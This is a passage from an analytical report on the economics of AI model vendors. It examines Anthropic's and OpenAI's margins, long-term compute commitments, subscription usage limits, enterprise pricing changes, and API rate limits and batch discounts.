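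These figures are more consistent than they appear. The estimate of over 70% covers a period when margins were still rising quickly. The figure for additional revenue can be calculated from the accounts. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue rose by $15.1 billion and the cost of serving tokens rose by $1.4 billion, so Anthropic kept 91% of the additional revenue after serving costs.

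The podcast also mentions a "compute margin" of 41%. That is so close to the floor that SemiAnalysis must be subtracting training costs as well as serving costs. Muppidi's compute margin for OpenAI does not subtract training costs, so the two figures are not comparable.

API sales probably have a higher gross margin than Anthropic's average. In the first half of 2026, customers who pay by use spent $13.1 billion and subscribers about $3.2 billion. If the gross margin on subscriptions was 60%, the margin on usage-based sales was 91%, just above the range that the comparison with open models suggested. Subscribers as a group would have paid more than they cost even if they had accounted for all $2.4 billion of serving costs, whatever Anthropic lost on the heaviest users.

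None of these margins accounts for the share of customer payments that cloud companies keep. Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and these channels supply about 48% of Anthropic's revenue, according to 许. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and treats the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. The share therefore reduces the operating result but not the gross margin.

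Suppose cloud companies keep 20 cents of each dollar customers spend through them. Their share would equal almost 10% of all Anthropic's revenue. Counting it as a direct cost would lower the first-half margin from 85% to about 76%, and the third-quarter floor from 42% to about 32%. Serving would still be very profitable, but a customer who negotiates through a cloud company is negotiating a price that has to provide revenue for both the cloud company and Anthropic.

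OpenAI, by contrast, treats Microsoft as the main seller of OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and records only its own share, which Futurum Group estimates at about 20 cents per dollar. A $100 sale of this kind would therefore add $100 to Anthropic's revenue but only about $20 to OpenAI's. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, but the difference slightly distorts any comparison of the two companies' revenues or margins.

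### OpenAI's three margins for 2025

Three different margins have circulated for OpenAI in 2025. Muppidi reported a compute margin of 70% in October. Press reports gave a gross margin of 33% for the year. OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion and cost of revenue of $7.5 billion imply a gross margin of about 43%. One way to reconcile them is to convert each percentage to dollars as if it applied to the whole year's revenue.

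| Margin | Costs it implies on revenue of $13.07bn |
|---|---|
| 70% compute margin | $3.9bn |
| 43% gross margin | $7.5bn |
| 33% gross margin | $8.8bn |

The first figure covers only paying users and comes from a single month late in the year. If the margin was lower earlier in the year, serving those users cost more than $3.9 billion. At an average compute margin of 60%, for example, it would have cost $5.2 billion.

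ChatGPT's free users probably account for most of the rest. If the compute margin averaged 60%, the total cost of revenue exceeded the cost of serving paying users by $2.3 billion using the 43% figure, or $3.5 billion using the 33% figure. If it averaged 70%, the difference was $3.6 billion or $4.8 billion. These amounts are upper limits on the cost of free users, since cost of revenue normally also includes smaller items such as customer support and payment fees.

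The remaining $1.3 billion difference between the two gross margins could come from the inconsistent treatment of free users that Sevilla and colleagues inferred. Moving $1.3 billion of the cost of serving free users from cost of revenue to marketing would raise the gross margin from 33% to 43%. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

Free users accounted for only a small part of OpenAI's loss. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's total costs at $34 billion, which implies an operating loss of about $21 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Microsoft received nearly half of the $34 billion, including about 81% of the cost of revenue. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, so OpenAI's margins depend heavily on prices it agreed with one of its investors.

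Brookhart and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $100 billion. Sacra estimates Anthropic's share that month at $65 billion, which leaves roughly $35 billion for OpenAI. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August, and OpenAI has begun testing advertisements on its free version and its cheapest plan. It has not published its cost of revenue for 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether its gross margin has risen as steeply as Anthropic's.

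In 许's account, the SemiAnalysis analysts say that the cost of free users and a historically low share of usage-based revenue have reduced OpenAI's margin. Anthropic is less affected because about 80% of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use. OpenAI may earn more than a 33% or 43% margin on the tokens an enterprise buys. If paying users left a margin of 70% on average, as Muppidi reported, business customers were helping to cover the cost of serving free users.

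### Computing that Anthropic owes and customers who can leave

In its amendment of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing. Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a further $381 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic expects to pay most of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

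Commentators have also published smaller totals, because they counted different contracts and used earlier versions of the filing. Tully added up seven infrastructure agreements worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value, so it must pay for about $441 billion of capacity even if it doesn't need it.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, about a fifth of what it owes its suppliers for the following year alone. Kahn reports that many of its contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing product for lawyers.

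Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, highlights Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that qualifying customers from a year ago, excluding individual subscribers, now spend about nine times as much. No public software company has come close to that rate, but businesses that can increase their spending ninefold without signing anything can also reduce it quickly.

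Anthropic's revenue must grow much more to cover its commitments. If it expensed the whole $70.7 billion over the coming year, and compute again took 58% of revenue, it would need about $122 billion in revenue. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year, which would require about $234 billion in annual revenue if compute took half. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, also concludes that revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

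Commitments of this kind affect prices because they change what a vendor should do when demand is weak. Suppose a vendor's chips cost 50 and can serve 100 worth of use at list price. If demand falls by half, the vendor earns 50. It keeps 25 of that if it can hand back the idle chips and pay only 25 for the rest, but it keeps nothing if it has to pay for all of them.

If a 30% price cut would fill the chips again, revenue would be 70 and costs 50, leaving a profit of 20. A vendor that can hand back chips would earn more by keeping its price and shrinking, but one committed to paying for its chips would earn more by cutting its price. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in fixed commitments is therefore likely to try to keep its sales volume in a downturn, and its customers could see prices fall even if the cost of serving them had not.

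The example leaves out that Anthropic can use idle chips for training, as DeepSeek does at night, so spare capacity still has some value. But training brings in no money until a new model is on sale, and Anthropic has to pay its suppliers in the meantime.

The commitments also give Anthropic a reason to offer discounts in exchange for guaranteed revenue. Kahn reports that it has increasingly tried to move enterprises onto multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with cheaper tokens in return for a fixed minimum spend. Its contracted revenue rose from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion in the third quarter. Customers can infer little from such a discount about the cost of serving them, because Anthropic is giving up part of its margin to shift some of the risk of unused chips onto them.

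Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that Anthropic must commit to computing capacity years ahead, when it can only guess at its future revenue. It could lose customers to competitors if it arranges too little, or be unable to pay its bills if it arranges too much. EconoTimes reports that he described planning for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes. If Anthropic does plan this cautiously, it should expect demand to exceed its plan and leave it short of chips most of the time.

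When Anthropic runs short of chips, it has to limit its customers or rent more chips at short notice. It would rather rent, because serving customers stays profitable even when chips are more expensive. If serving normally costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue, capacity at one and a half times the usual price raises that to about 22 cents, and Anthropic still keeps 78. The $5.0 billion of short-term computing lowered its overall margin, but turning away customers who pay by the token would have cost it more, to the extent that the chips were used to serve them. So when a vendor with similar margins limits customers who pay by the token, the most likely explanation is that it could not get enough chips in time.

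### Whether training belongs in the margin

Readers of Anthropic's S-1 drew very different conclusions about the business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of 2026 and the $131 billion Anthropic still had of the $141 billion it had raised. A SemiAnalysis analyst remarked that Anthropic was spending a dime to sell a dollar's worth of goods. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, describes Anthropic as "a bank with a money-losing AI side gig" because the $1.1 billion of interest on its cash exceeded its operating loss of about $700 million.

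Kedrosky's arithmetic is right for the half-year, but the whole loss came in the first quarter, and the second quarter was profitable before interest. Kahn worries that Anthropic's bills are fixed while its customers can switch vendors. Kedrosky worries that falling token prices could reduce the 80% of revenue that comes from customers who pay by use. Neither argues that Anthropic sells tokens for less than they cost to serve, and an 85% gross margin does not remove either risk.

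Armstrong gives another reason to doubt that gross margin is the right measure. Models more than six months old brought in less than 20% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If Anthropic stopped training, it could keep its 85% gross margin for a few months, but customers would soon move to competitors' newer models. On this view, training is a recurring cost of selling models, and the 45% margin left after all computing costs in the first half is a better measure of what Anthropic earns.

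The argument is strong but probably overstated. Customers moved to the newer models because Anthropic offered them, and many might have stayed with the old ones otherwise. Anthropic's revenue also grew fourteenfold in a year, and it is training models for a much larger market than it has now, so part of the $6.5 billion is investment in growth. The right figure is between 45% and 85%, depending on how much training Anthropic would need just to keep its current customers.

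Sevilla and colleagues tried to answer a similar question for OpenAI by treating GPT-5 as a business of its own. They compared what it earned during its few months as OpenAI's main model with the cost of the research that came before it. GPT-5 earned more than it cost to serve, but probably not enough to cover that research. Their estimates rely on press reports and on a judgement about how to assign research costs to each model. Anthropic's margins in 2026 are much higher than OpenAI's were then, so its recent models may well have earned enough to cover the research behind them.

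The more favourable readers admit that the outcome depends on growth. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, thinks that Anthropic can become reliably profitable, but that the filing does not show whether it can grow fast enough to pay for the computing it has promised to buy. The SemiAnalysis analysts consider the burden manageable. They put Anthropic's commitments at $500 billion, about six times its annualised revenue of $80 billion, whereas OpenAI once had commitments of $1.4 trillion, seventy times its annualised revenue of $20 billion. Using the later total of $900.9 billion and the same revenue, Anthropic's ratio is about eleven. That is still far below OpenAI's, but the comparison is with OpenAI at its most stretched, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's burden is manageable.

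Anthropic can afford a deep discount for almost any single customer, but it cannot give everyone the same discount unless they use far more. At the first half's costs, prices would have to fall by about 85% before Anthropic lost money on serving alone. But if average prices had been 15% lower in the third quarter, with no extra use, its adjusted operating profit would have vanished. Lower prices and discounts already took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Armstrong argues that Anthropic has to increase volume faster than it cuts prices, because it has committed to its costs years ahead. Now that Anthropic's margins are public, Parekh expects OpenAI to consider them when setting its own prices.

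## Claude subscriptions: flat prices and usage limits

Subscriptions brought in about $3.2 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Individual subscribers pay the same each month regardless of how much they use Claude, so Anthropic limits how much use each plan includes.

Runbear (2026), which sells AI agents for workplace chat, lists the individual plans on sale in November. Pro costs $20 a month, Max $100 and Ultra $200. All three include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which draws on the same allowance as ordinary chats. Subscribers who run out can wait for the next reset, upgrade, or pay API rates to continue.

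### Five-hour windows and weekly limits

Until August 2025, the main limit on a Claude plan reset every five hours. That kind of limit controls how fast people can use Claude but has little effect on their total use. Someone who codes during office hours uses about two five-hour windows a day, or ten a week. A script that starts a new job at every reset can use 33 a week.

In late July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly usage limits for its Pro and Max plans. It estimated that the limits would apply to less than 5% of subscribers, according to the notice quoted by software developer Willison (2025). Some people were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

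In an email to subscribers, which thebestmoshe posted on the forum Hacker News in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic blamed account sharing, the resale of access and continuous use for straining capacity for everyone. From 28 August, it would apply one weekly limit to all models together and another to Opus 4 alone. Most people on the $100 Max plan could expect 140 to 280 hours of the cheaper Sonnet 4 a week, and 15 to 35 hours of Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so subscribers could reach the top of the Sonnet range only by running agents in parallel.

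Anthropic spent about 88 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving its models in the first half of 2025. Even if serving tokens cost only half that share of their list price, or 44%, Anthropic would have lost money on a heavy user with a $200 plan once they had used about $450 worth of tokens at list price.

Anthropic raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50% from 13 May 2026, according to its *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). It had just agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, and *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the deal allowed higher limits. The timing suggests that a shortage of chips had kept the limits low.

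At the end of August, Anthropic said that it would permanently raise the standard limits by 25% from 14 September. This replaced a temporary 50% increase that was still running, so it cut everyone's current allowance by 17%. Reece (2026), who reproduced the announcement on his blog, had to read it several times before he saw that it was bad news.

### Outside agents and a separate meter

Some subscribers used their plans to run third-party agents. The most popular was OpenClaw, which is open source. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plan limits for these agents. It offered them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and up to 30% off prepaid bundles, according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users*. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher than before.

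Anthropic probably cut outside agents off from its subscription plans partly to steer customers towards its own tools. A token costs Anthropic the same to serve whichever program requests it. Outside agents could cost more in total because they run unattended and use more of each allowance, but Claude Code can also run unattended, and Anthropic left it in the plans.

Later that month, some people found that the $20 Pro plan no longer included Claude Code. After a backlash, Anthropic said this was a test on a small share of users, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). Pro still includes Claude Code.

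In May, Anthropic announced that outside agents could return, but with a separate monthly credit. Zed, which makes a code editor, reported that from 15 June the credit would be $20 on Pro and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans then on sale. Users would pay API rates for any further use.

Each credit equalled the price of the plan. If serving costs 25% of list price, a fully used $200 credit would cost Anthropic $50. The same $200 plan allowed about $8,000 of use through Anthropic's own tools. Outside agents were effectively on metered pricing, while Claude Code kept its flat price.

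### OpenAI's Codex plans

OpenAI includes its coding agent, Codex, in paid ChatGPT plans and has used generous limits to attract Anthropic's customers. When Anthropic announced the separate meter, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

In October 2026, OpenAI planned to reduce the usage limits on its $200 plan. It then dropped the idea and doubled the limits on its $100, $200 and $500 plans and on Business Premium seats. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) attributes the reversal to user complaints. Serving costs are unlikely to have changed much between the two decisions, so fear of losing customers explains the reversal better than costs do.

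OpenAI has also changed how it measures use. In April it began counting Codex use in tokens instead of messages. In November it told customers that it had been undercounting the usage from some GPT-6.2 requests. Gupta (2026) explains in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the correction meant customers would reach their limits sooner at the same price.

In December, ChatGPT, Codex and an agent called Work will start sharing one token allowance, with only quick "Instant" chats exempt, according to *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the new allowance, so subscribers cannot tell in advance whether they will get more or less for their money.

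### Why uneven use undermines a flat price

Sudip Roy, who formerly ran inference at the AI company Cohere, says that subscription prices assume most customers will use less than they are allowed. He told reporters that customers who keep reaching the limit wipe out the margin, according to LongPort's *Demand Surges, Computing Power Strained! Anthropic Adjusts Claude Enterprise Pricing*.

Light users help pay for heavy ones only if both buy the same plan, and they may not. Anthropic's prospectus shows how much use varies. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code averaged less than $75 a month. According to Runbear, the top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, which comes to nearly $1,500.

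Suppose Anthropic offered all these people a flat price of $200. Someone who spends $75 would refuse, while someone who spends $1,500 would save $1,300. If serving costs 25% of list price, each $1,500 user would cost $375 to serve and Anthropic would lose $175. At 15%, it would lose $25. Raising the price to $400 would cover the cost but drive away everyone who uses $300 worth, a problem economists call adverse selection.

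A flat price also encourages subscribers to use more, because another job costs them nothing extra until they reach the limit. One developer in the Hacker News discussion runs Claude Code almost entirely overnight. The work usually goes wrong, so he corrects the instructions and starts again. If he paid by the token, he would pay for every failed run.

Human attention limits chat use, because a person has to write each question and read the answer. Axios estimates that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests. A vendor that once relied on human attention to limit use now has to set the limit itself.

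### When a plan breaks even

SemiAnalysis bought each of Anthropic's and OpenAI's individual plans in June 2026 and ran long coding jobs until it reached the weekly limits. It then priced the tokens at API rates. CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) reproduces the results, from which we can calculate how much of an allowance the average subscriber can use before the vendor loses money:

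break-even utilisation = plan price ÷ (allowance at list price × serving cost as a share of list price)

The $200 Claude plan allowed $8,000 of use at list price. If serving costs 25% of list price, the full allowance costs Anthropic $2,000, ten times the plan's price.

| Plan in June 2026 | Monthly price | Maximum use at list price | Break-even if serving costs 25% | Break-even if serving costs 15% |
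|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 20% | 33.3% |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 20% | 33.3% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 10% | 16.7% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 11.4% | 19% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 11.4% | 19% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 5.7% | 9.5% |

Parekh reports that Anthropic quoted a gross margin of about 75% to a business partner, which corresponds to the 25% assumption. The 15% comes from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026. OpenAI's costs may differ from either. *SemiAnalysis Tokenomics* (Fireside Alpha, 2026) summarises a discussion in which SemiAnalysis analysts put the break-even for the two $200 plans at 5.7% to 10%, which matches the 25% column. It also gives the Codex allowance as about $12,000 instead of $14,000, which would raise the lower figure to 6.7%.

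The most expensive plans are the riskiest for vendors because their allowances grow faster than their prices. Max 20x cost ten times as much as Pro but allowed twenty times as much use. By November, Anthropic was advertising its $200 plan, Ultra, with only ten times Pro's weekly allowance. If Pro's allowance has stayed the same, Anthropic breaks even on Ultra at the same utilisation as on Pro.

The averages can hide large losses. At a serving cost of 25%, Anthropic loses $1,800 a month on a Max 20x subscriber who uses the full allowance. A subscriber who uses 2% of it costs $40 to serve, which leaves $160, so Anthropic needs about eleven subscribers like this to cover the loss.

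A subscriber can be unprofitable without running agents day and night. Willison, who calls himself a moderately heavy user, pays $100 a month each for his Claude and Codex plans. In 30 days he used $1,200 of Claude tokens and $980 of Codex tokens at API prices. His Claude use was about 60% of the allowance that SemiAnalysis measured, and would have cost Anthropic $180 to $300 to serve.

Even so, as Anthropic's accounts showed, subscribers as a group paid more than they cost to serve in the first half of 2026.

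### Do generous plans prove a 97% margin?

CodeSOTA uses the table's allowances to argue that vendors' API margins must be very high. If a $200 payment covers the cost of serving tokens with a list price of $14,000, serving costs at most 1.4% of list price and the margin is at least 98.6%. For the $200 Claude plan, the same calculation gives a margin of at least 97.5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes, as CodeSOTA acknowledges, that vendors do not lose money on fully used plans. Anthropic's notice, which described a few outlying subscribers as "very costly to support", is strong evidence against that assumption. CodeSOTA's own model of subscription margins also contradicts it. The model uses an API margin of 92%, so a fully used $200 Claude plan would cost $640 to serve.

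Anthropic's accounts allow another test. In the first half of 2026, customers who pay by use spent $13.1 billion. If Anthropic's margin on those sales was 97%, they accounted for about $0.4 billion of the company's $2.4 billion in serving costs, leaving $2.0 billion for subscribers. If serving subscribers also cost 3% of list price, that $2.0 billion would cover use worth about $67 billion at list price, or 21 times what subscribers paid.

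Pro and Max 5x allowed usage worth at most 20 times their price, and Max 20x allowed at most 40 times. For the API margin to be 97%, the average subscriber would have to use nearly all of the allowance on the two cheaper plans, or half of it on Max 20x. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic had expected less than 5% of subscribers to reach the weekly limits. If the API margin was about 91%, subscribers would have used between four and five times what they paid, which is much more plausible.

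The plans still suggest that API margins are wide. If the average buyer of the plan with the $14,000 allowance uses 10% of it and OpenAI breaks even, serving that usage costs about 14% of its API list price, which leaves a margin of about 86%. This estimate depends on average utilisation, which neither vendor publishes.

### Team and Enterprise

Anthropic's business customers choose between two plans that charge for use in opposite ways.

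| | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly seat price | $20 to $25 standard, $100 to $125 premium | $20, before any negotiated terms |
| Size | 2 to 150 people | At least 20 seats, or 50 through sales staff |
| Use included | An allowance per seat, plus up to $500 a month in shared API credits | None |
| Further use | API rates, if the employer allows it | API rates from the first token |

Anthropic's *Extra usage for Claude for Work Team and Enterprise plans* explains that an employer on a Team plan can let staff continue at API rates after they use up their allowance, and can cap the extra spending. Enterprise seats have no usage limits, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*. Because Enterprise usage is metered, Anthropic has a reason to encourage heavy use rather than limit it. A person who uses $1,500 worth of tokens a month loses Anthropic money on a $200 flat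 plan, but on Enterprise leaves it with $1,125 to $1,275 after serving costs.

Enterprise used to work more like Team. Gizmodo's *Anthropic is jacking up the price for power users* describes a flat fee of up to $200 per user a month that included a set amount of discounted tokens. An Anthropic spokesperson said the change happened in November 2025, but many customers learned of it only at renewal. McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Anthropic Changes Pricing to Bill Firms Based on AI Use*, reported in April 2026 that businesses with heavy users would probably pay significantly more.

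According to *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026), some customers also had to commit to a monthly sum based on Anthropic's estimate of their use. Employers still on the older seats keep their allowances until their contracts come up for renewal.

Large employers now have to ration Claude use themselves, whereas Anthropic does it for subscribers. In October 2026, Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators monthly budgets that a group can share and an "Efficient mode" that restricts staff to the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models.

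### Pylon and the 150-user line

Pylon, which makes customer-support software, reached the 150-seat boundary between the Team and Enterprise plans in June 2026. Its chief executive, Marty Kausas, wrote that passing 150 seats would raise its Anthropic bill from $400,000 to $1.4 million a year, according to Business Insider's *AI founder declares the 'era of token-maxxing is coming to an end'*. The bill would rise because Pylon would lose its Team allowances, not because it expected to use much more AI.

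For 150 people, the old bill averaged about $222 per person a month, and the new one would average $778. Of the new total of $1.4 million a year, $36,000 would be for Enterprise seats at $20 a month, and about $1.36 million would be for tokens at API rates.

Even if all 150 people at Pylon had premium Team seats at $125 a month, the seats would have cost $225,000 a year, so at least $175,000 of Pylon's old bill must have been for use beyond the allowances. If Pylon's use stayed the same, its seats included tokens worth about $1.2 million at API rates, at least five times what the seats cost.

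Pylon's old bill of $400,000 probably still covered Anthropic's serving costs. Tokens with a list price of $1.36 million would cost about $205,000 to serve if serving costs are 15% of list price, or $341,000 if they are 25%. The move would raise Anthropic's margin after serving costs from 15–49% to 76–85%.

The jump in price above 150 users looks more like a judgement that larger companies can pay more and are less likely to leave than a response to serving costs or a chip shortage. Pylon doesn't become more expensive to serve when it adds its 151st user, so the jump is hard to explain by serving cost. A chip shortage is a better explanation, since Anthropic could use the chips that serve Team customers at a low price to serve API customers at full price. But a shortage would be a reason to restrict heavy use at companies of every size.

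Kausas responded by finding out who was spending the money. Pylon's engineers each used $3,107 of Claude a month, according to Growth Unhinged, a newsletter about software sales. That figure probably values tokens at API rates, because at that level the usage of just eleven engineers would exceed the whole $400,000 bill in a year. The ten-person support team used more than $11,000 a month, partly because every customer ticket triggered a $2 investigation. Kausas himself spent $4,000 in a few days analyzing lost sales.

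Chandonnet (2026), in *AI token costs are forcing companies to rethink how they hire*, reports that Pylon capped token use for some non-technical staff, and its finance chief looked for other places to add caps. Support staff had to ask for approval to use more tokens. Kausas considered the engineers' spending worthwhile but saw little return from marketing and sales. He did not want to deny engineers AI because he thought they would leave.

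### How people adapt to limits

The evidence on how limits change behaviour comes mostly from interviews and online comments, so it shows what some people do but not how many do it. In the discussion that thebestmoshe started, one ChatGPT subscriber had 100 messages a week with o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, and could not see how many were left. He saved them for important questions and took the rest to a weaker model, so he used much less than he had paid for.

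Several others suspected that vendors hid the usage meter to encourage this kind of hoarding. One commenter thought it more likely that the companies had not got round to building one. Hiding the meter would save the vendor money, but a subscriber who uses very little may cancel. By May 2026, Claude Code users could check their usage by typing a command.

Resets affect when people work. One commenter described a project that queued jobs to start as soon as each five-hour window ended, keeping Claude running day and night. This defeats the purpose of a short window, which is to spread use out. A weekly limit makes such scripts less useful, but it is harder on people who run out early. The same commenter said losing the tool for a couple of days would be easier to accept than losing it for a week.

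Metering also leads companies to change models. Vanta, which sells compliance software, found that Opus 4.7 cost about as much per token as Opus 4.6 but used far more tokens per task. Its finance chief told Growth Unhinged that the company made the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 the default for everyday work and blocked Fable, Anthropic's most expensive model.

Companies can also give different departments different providers, as Growth Unhinged advises, so that no plan grows large enough to require an enterprise contract. A company of 200 could put 100 people on Claude Team and 100 on ChatGPT Business and keep flat prices for both groups. It would have to manage two sets of tools, but for a company in Pylon's position the saving could approach $1 million a year. Anthropic's rivals have noticed the opportunity. An OpenAI employee replied "How can we help?" when Kausas posted about his bill.

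## The Claude API: rate limits, batch discounts and reserved capacity

Anthropic sometimes has to refuse requests from customers who pay list price, even though it earns money on every token it sells at that price. Its supply of chips is fixed in the short run, while demand rises and falls with the working day. List prices stay the same from hour to hour, so customers have no reason to wait when all the chips are in use.

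According to Anthropic's *Errors*, a 429 error means the customer has exceeded a limit on its own account, and a 529 error means the whole API is overloaded, which can happen when traffic is high across all users. A customer far below its limits can still get a 529, because the limits are maximums and don't guarantee capacity.

### Limits and tiers

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens for each model, and a monthly spending cap for each tier. A customer that reaches the cap loses access until the next month unless it gets a higher limit.

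| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Opus 5.5, input and output tokens per minute | Fable 5.2, input and output tokens per minute | Time to reach the cap with Opus 5.5 at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 2 million and 400,000 | 500,000 and 100,000 | 31 minutes |
| Build | $1,000 | 5 million and 1 million | 1.5 million and 300,000 | 25 minutes |
| Scale | $200,000 | 10 million and 2 million | 4 million and 800,000 | 42 hours |

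The last column is calculated at list prices without caching. It shows that the per-minute limits mainly restrict bursts, while the spending cap restricts the monthly total.

As late as June 2026, customers moved up a tier by buying credits, and those who had bought $400 in total got the $200,000 cap. Anthropic now assigns tiers automatically, based on account standing and usage history, so past spending helps only as part of that history. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, no deposit or purchase raises a customer's tier, but customers who use at least half of their current limits can ask for more. The old $400 threshold was too low to pay for much capacity, so the tiers probably served mostly to screen out fraud and unpaid bills.

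The limits also show some signs of a chip shortage. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, but its token limits are only 25% to 40% as high. A Start customer using the full limits would pay $8 a minute for Fable and $16 for Opus. A vendor with plenty of chips would have little reason to restrict its more expensive model so tightly, although Anthropic may also worry more about misuse of a more capable model. Serving cost alone cannot explain the limits, because Haiku 5.5 has the same limits as Opus 5.5 even though its price for short prompts is a fortieth as high.

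Input counts towards the input limit when Anthropic first caches it, but not when the model rereads it from the cache. If 80% of a customer's input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million in practice. Rereading cached input takes little chip time, so this rule rewards customers for using less of that scarce resource.

### An agent fleet meets a token bucket

Anthropic enforces these limits with a method called a token bucket. The customer's allowance works like a bucket that refills at a steady rate until it is full, and each request draws tokens out:

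new level = the smaller of B and (old level + r × t − tokens used)

B is the bucket's capacity in tokens, r is the refill rate in tokens per second, and t is the time in seconds. For Opus 5.5 output on the Scale tier, r is about 33,300. The example below assumes the bucket holds one minute's allowance, or 2 million tokens.

In the 50-step coding job from the start of the report, each step adds an average of 2,160 new input tokens and 500 output tokens. If each agent takes one step every 15 seconds, the Scale tier's request limit allows 3,250 agents at once, its input token limit about 1,150, and its output token limit 1,000. Without caching, each step would resend 59,000 tokens on average, and the input limit would allow only 42 agents.

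Suppose a company runs 1,500 of these agents with caching, at different stages of their jobs. They try to write 3 million output tokens a minute while the bucket refills at 2 million, so a full bucket is empty after two minutes. After that, the fleet can complete 4,000 steps a minute instead of 6,000. Requests beyond that rate get a 429 error, usually with the number of seconds to wait before retrying. The average step takes 22.5 seconds, and a job takes about 19 minutes instead of 12.5.

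Continuous refilling spreads out the delay. If the allowance reset once a minute instead, the fleet would use it up in 40 seconds and then sit idle for 20. At about $129 a minute, the fleet would also reach the Scale tier's monthly spending cap after about 26 hours.

Real fleets can hit a limit sooner than this. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, so a short burst can fail even if the total for that minute is under 60. It also applies ramp limits, which let a customer exceed its recent peak by only a fixed amount each minute. If all 1,500 agents started at once after a quiet weekend, Anthropic would probably refuse many of their requests even with the bucket full.

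### Paying for a different place in the queue

Anthropic gives a 50% discount to customers who can wait for their results. According to its *Batch processing*, a customer can submit up to 100,000 requests together and collect the results later. Most batches finish within an hour, though Anthropic may slow them down when demand is high. Requests that it has not started after 24 hours expire, and the customer pays nothing for them. The discount has been the same since Anthropic announced the service in October 2024 in *Introducing the Message Batches API* (2024).

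Batch jobs can still be very profitable. If serving costs 15% to 25% of list price, a half-price token leaves a margin of 50% to 70%. The cost may be even lower if the job runs on chips that would otherwise sit idle. The typical one-hour wait suggests that Anthropic has some spare chips at most times of day, even if it runs short at peak times.

Batches have their own queue limits and do not count against the customer's ordinary rate limits, so moving work into them frees room for urgent requests. They suit jobs such as classifying a million documents. An agent that must run a test on the company's own computers before its next step would need a separate batch for every step, so a 50-step job could take two days.

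Anthropic's fast mode offers up to 2.5 times the output speed at twice the normal price, down from six times in May 2026. In SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek's models, doubling the speed raised the serving cost four to eight times. If the same held for Claude, and ordinary serving costs 15% of list price, fast mode would have a margin of 40% to 70%. Fast mode also has its own rate limits.

Anthropic also used to sell priority access. Customers on its Priority Tier committed to a number of input and output tokens per minute on one model version for one to 12 months. In return, Anthropic processed their requests before other customers' and aimed for 99.5% uptime. Anthropic's *Service tiers* now lists this as a legacy product, open only to customers with existing commitments and unavailable on newer models such as Opus 5.5. Other customers have to negotiate committed capacity with the sales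 team. Anthropic may have wanted to set terms customer by customer, or to avoid promising chips it was not sure to have. The French vendor Mistral still offers priority access, but Mistral's *Priority Tier* makes it conditional on available capacity.

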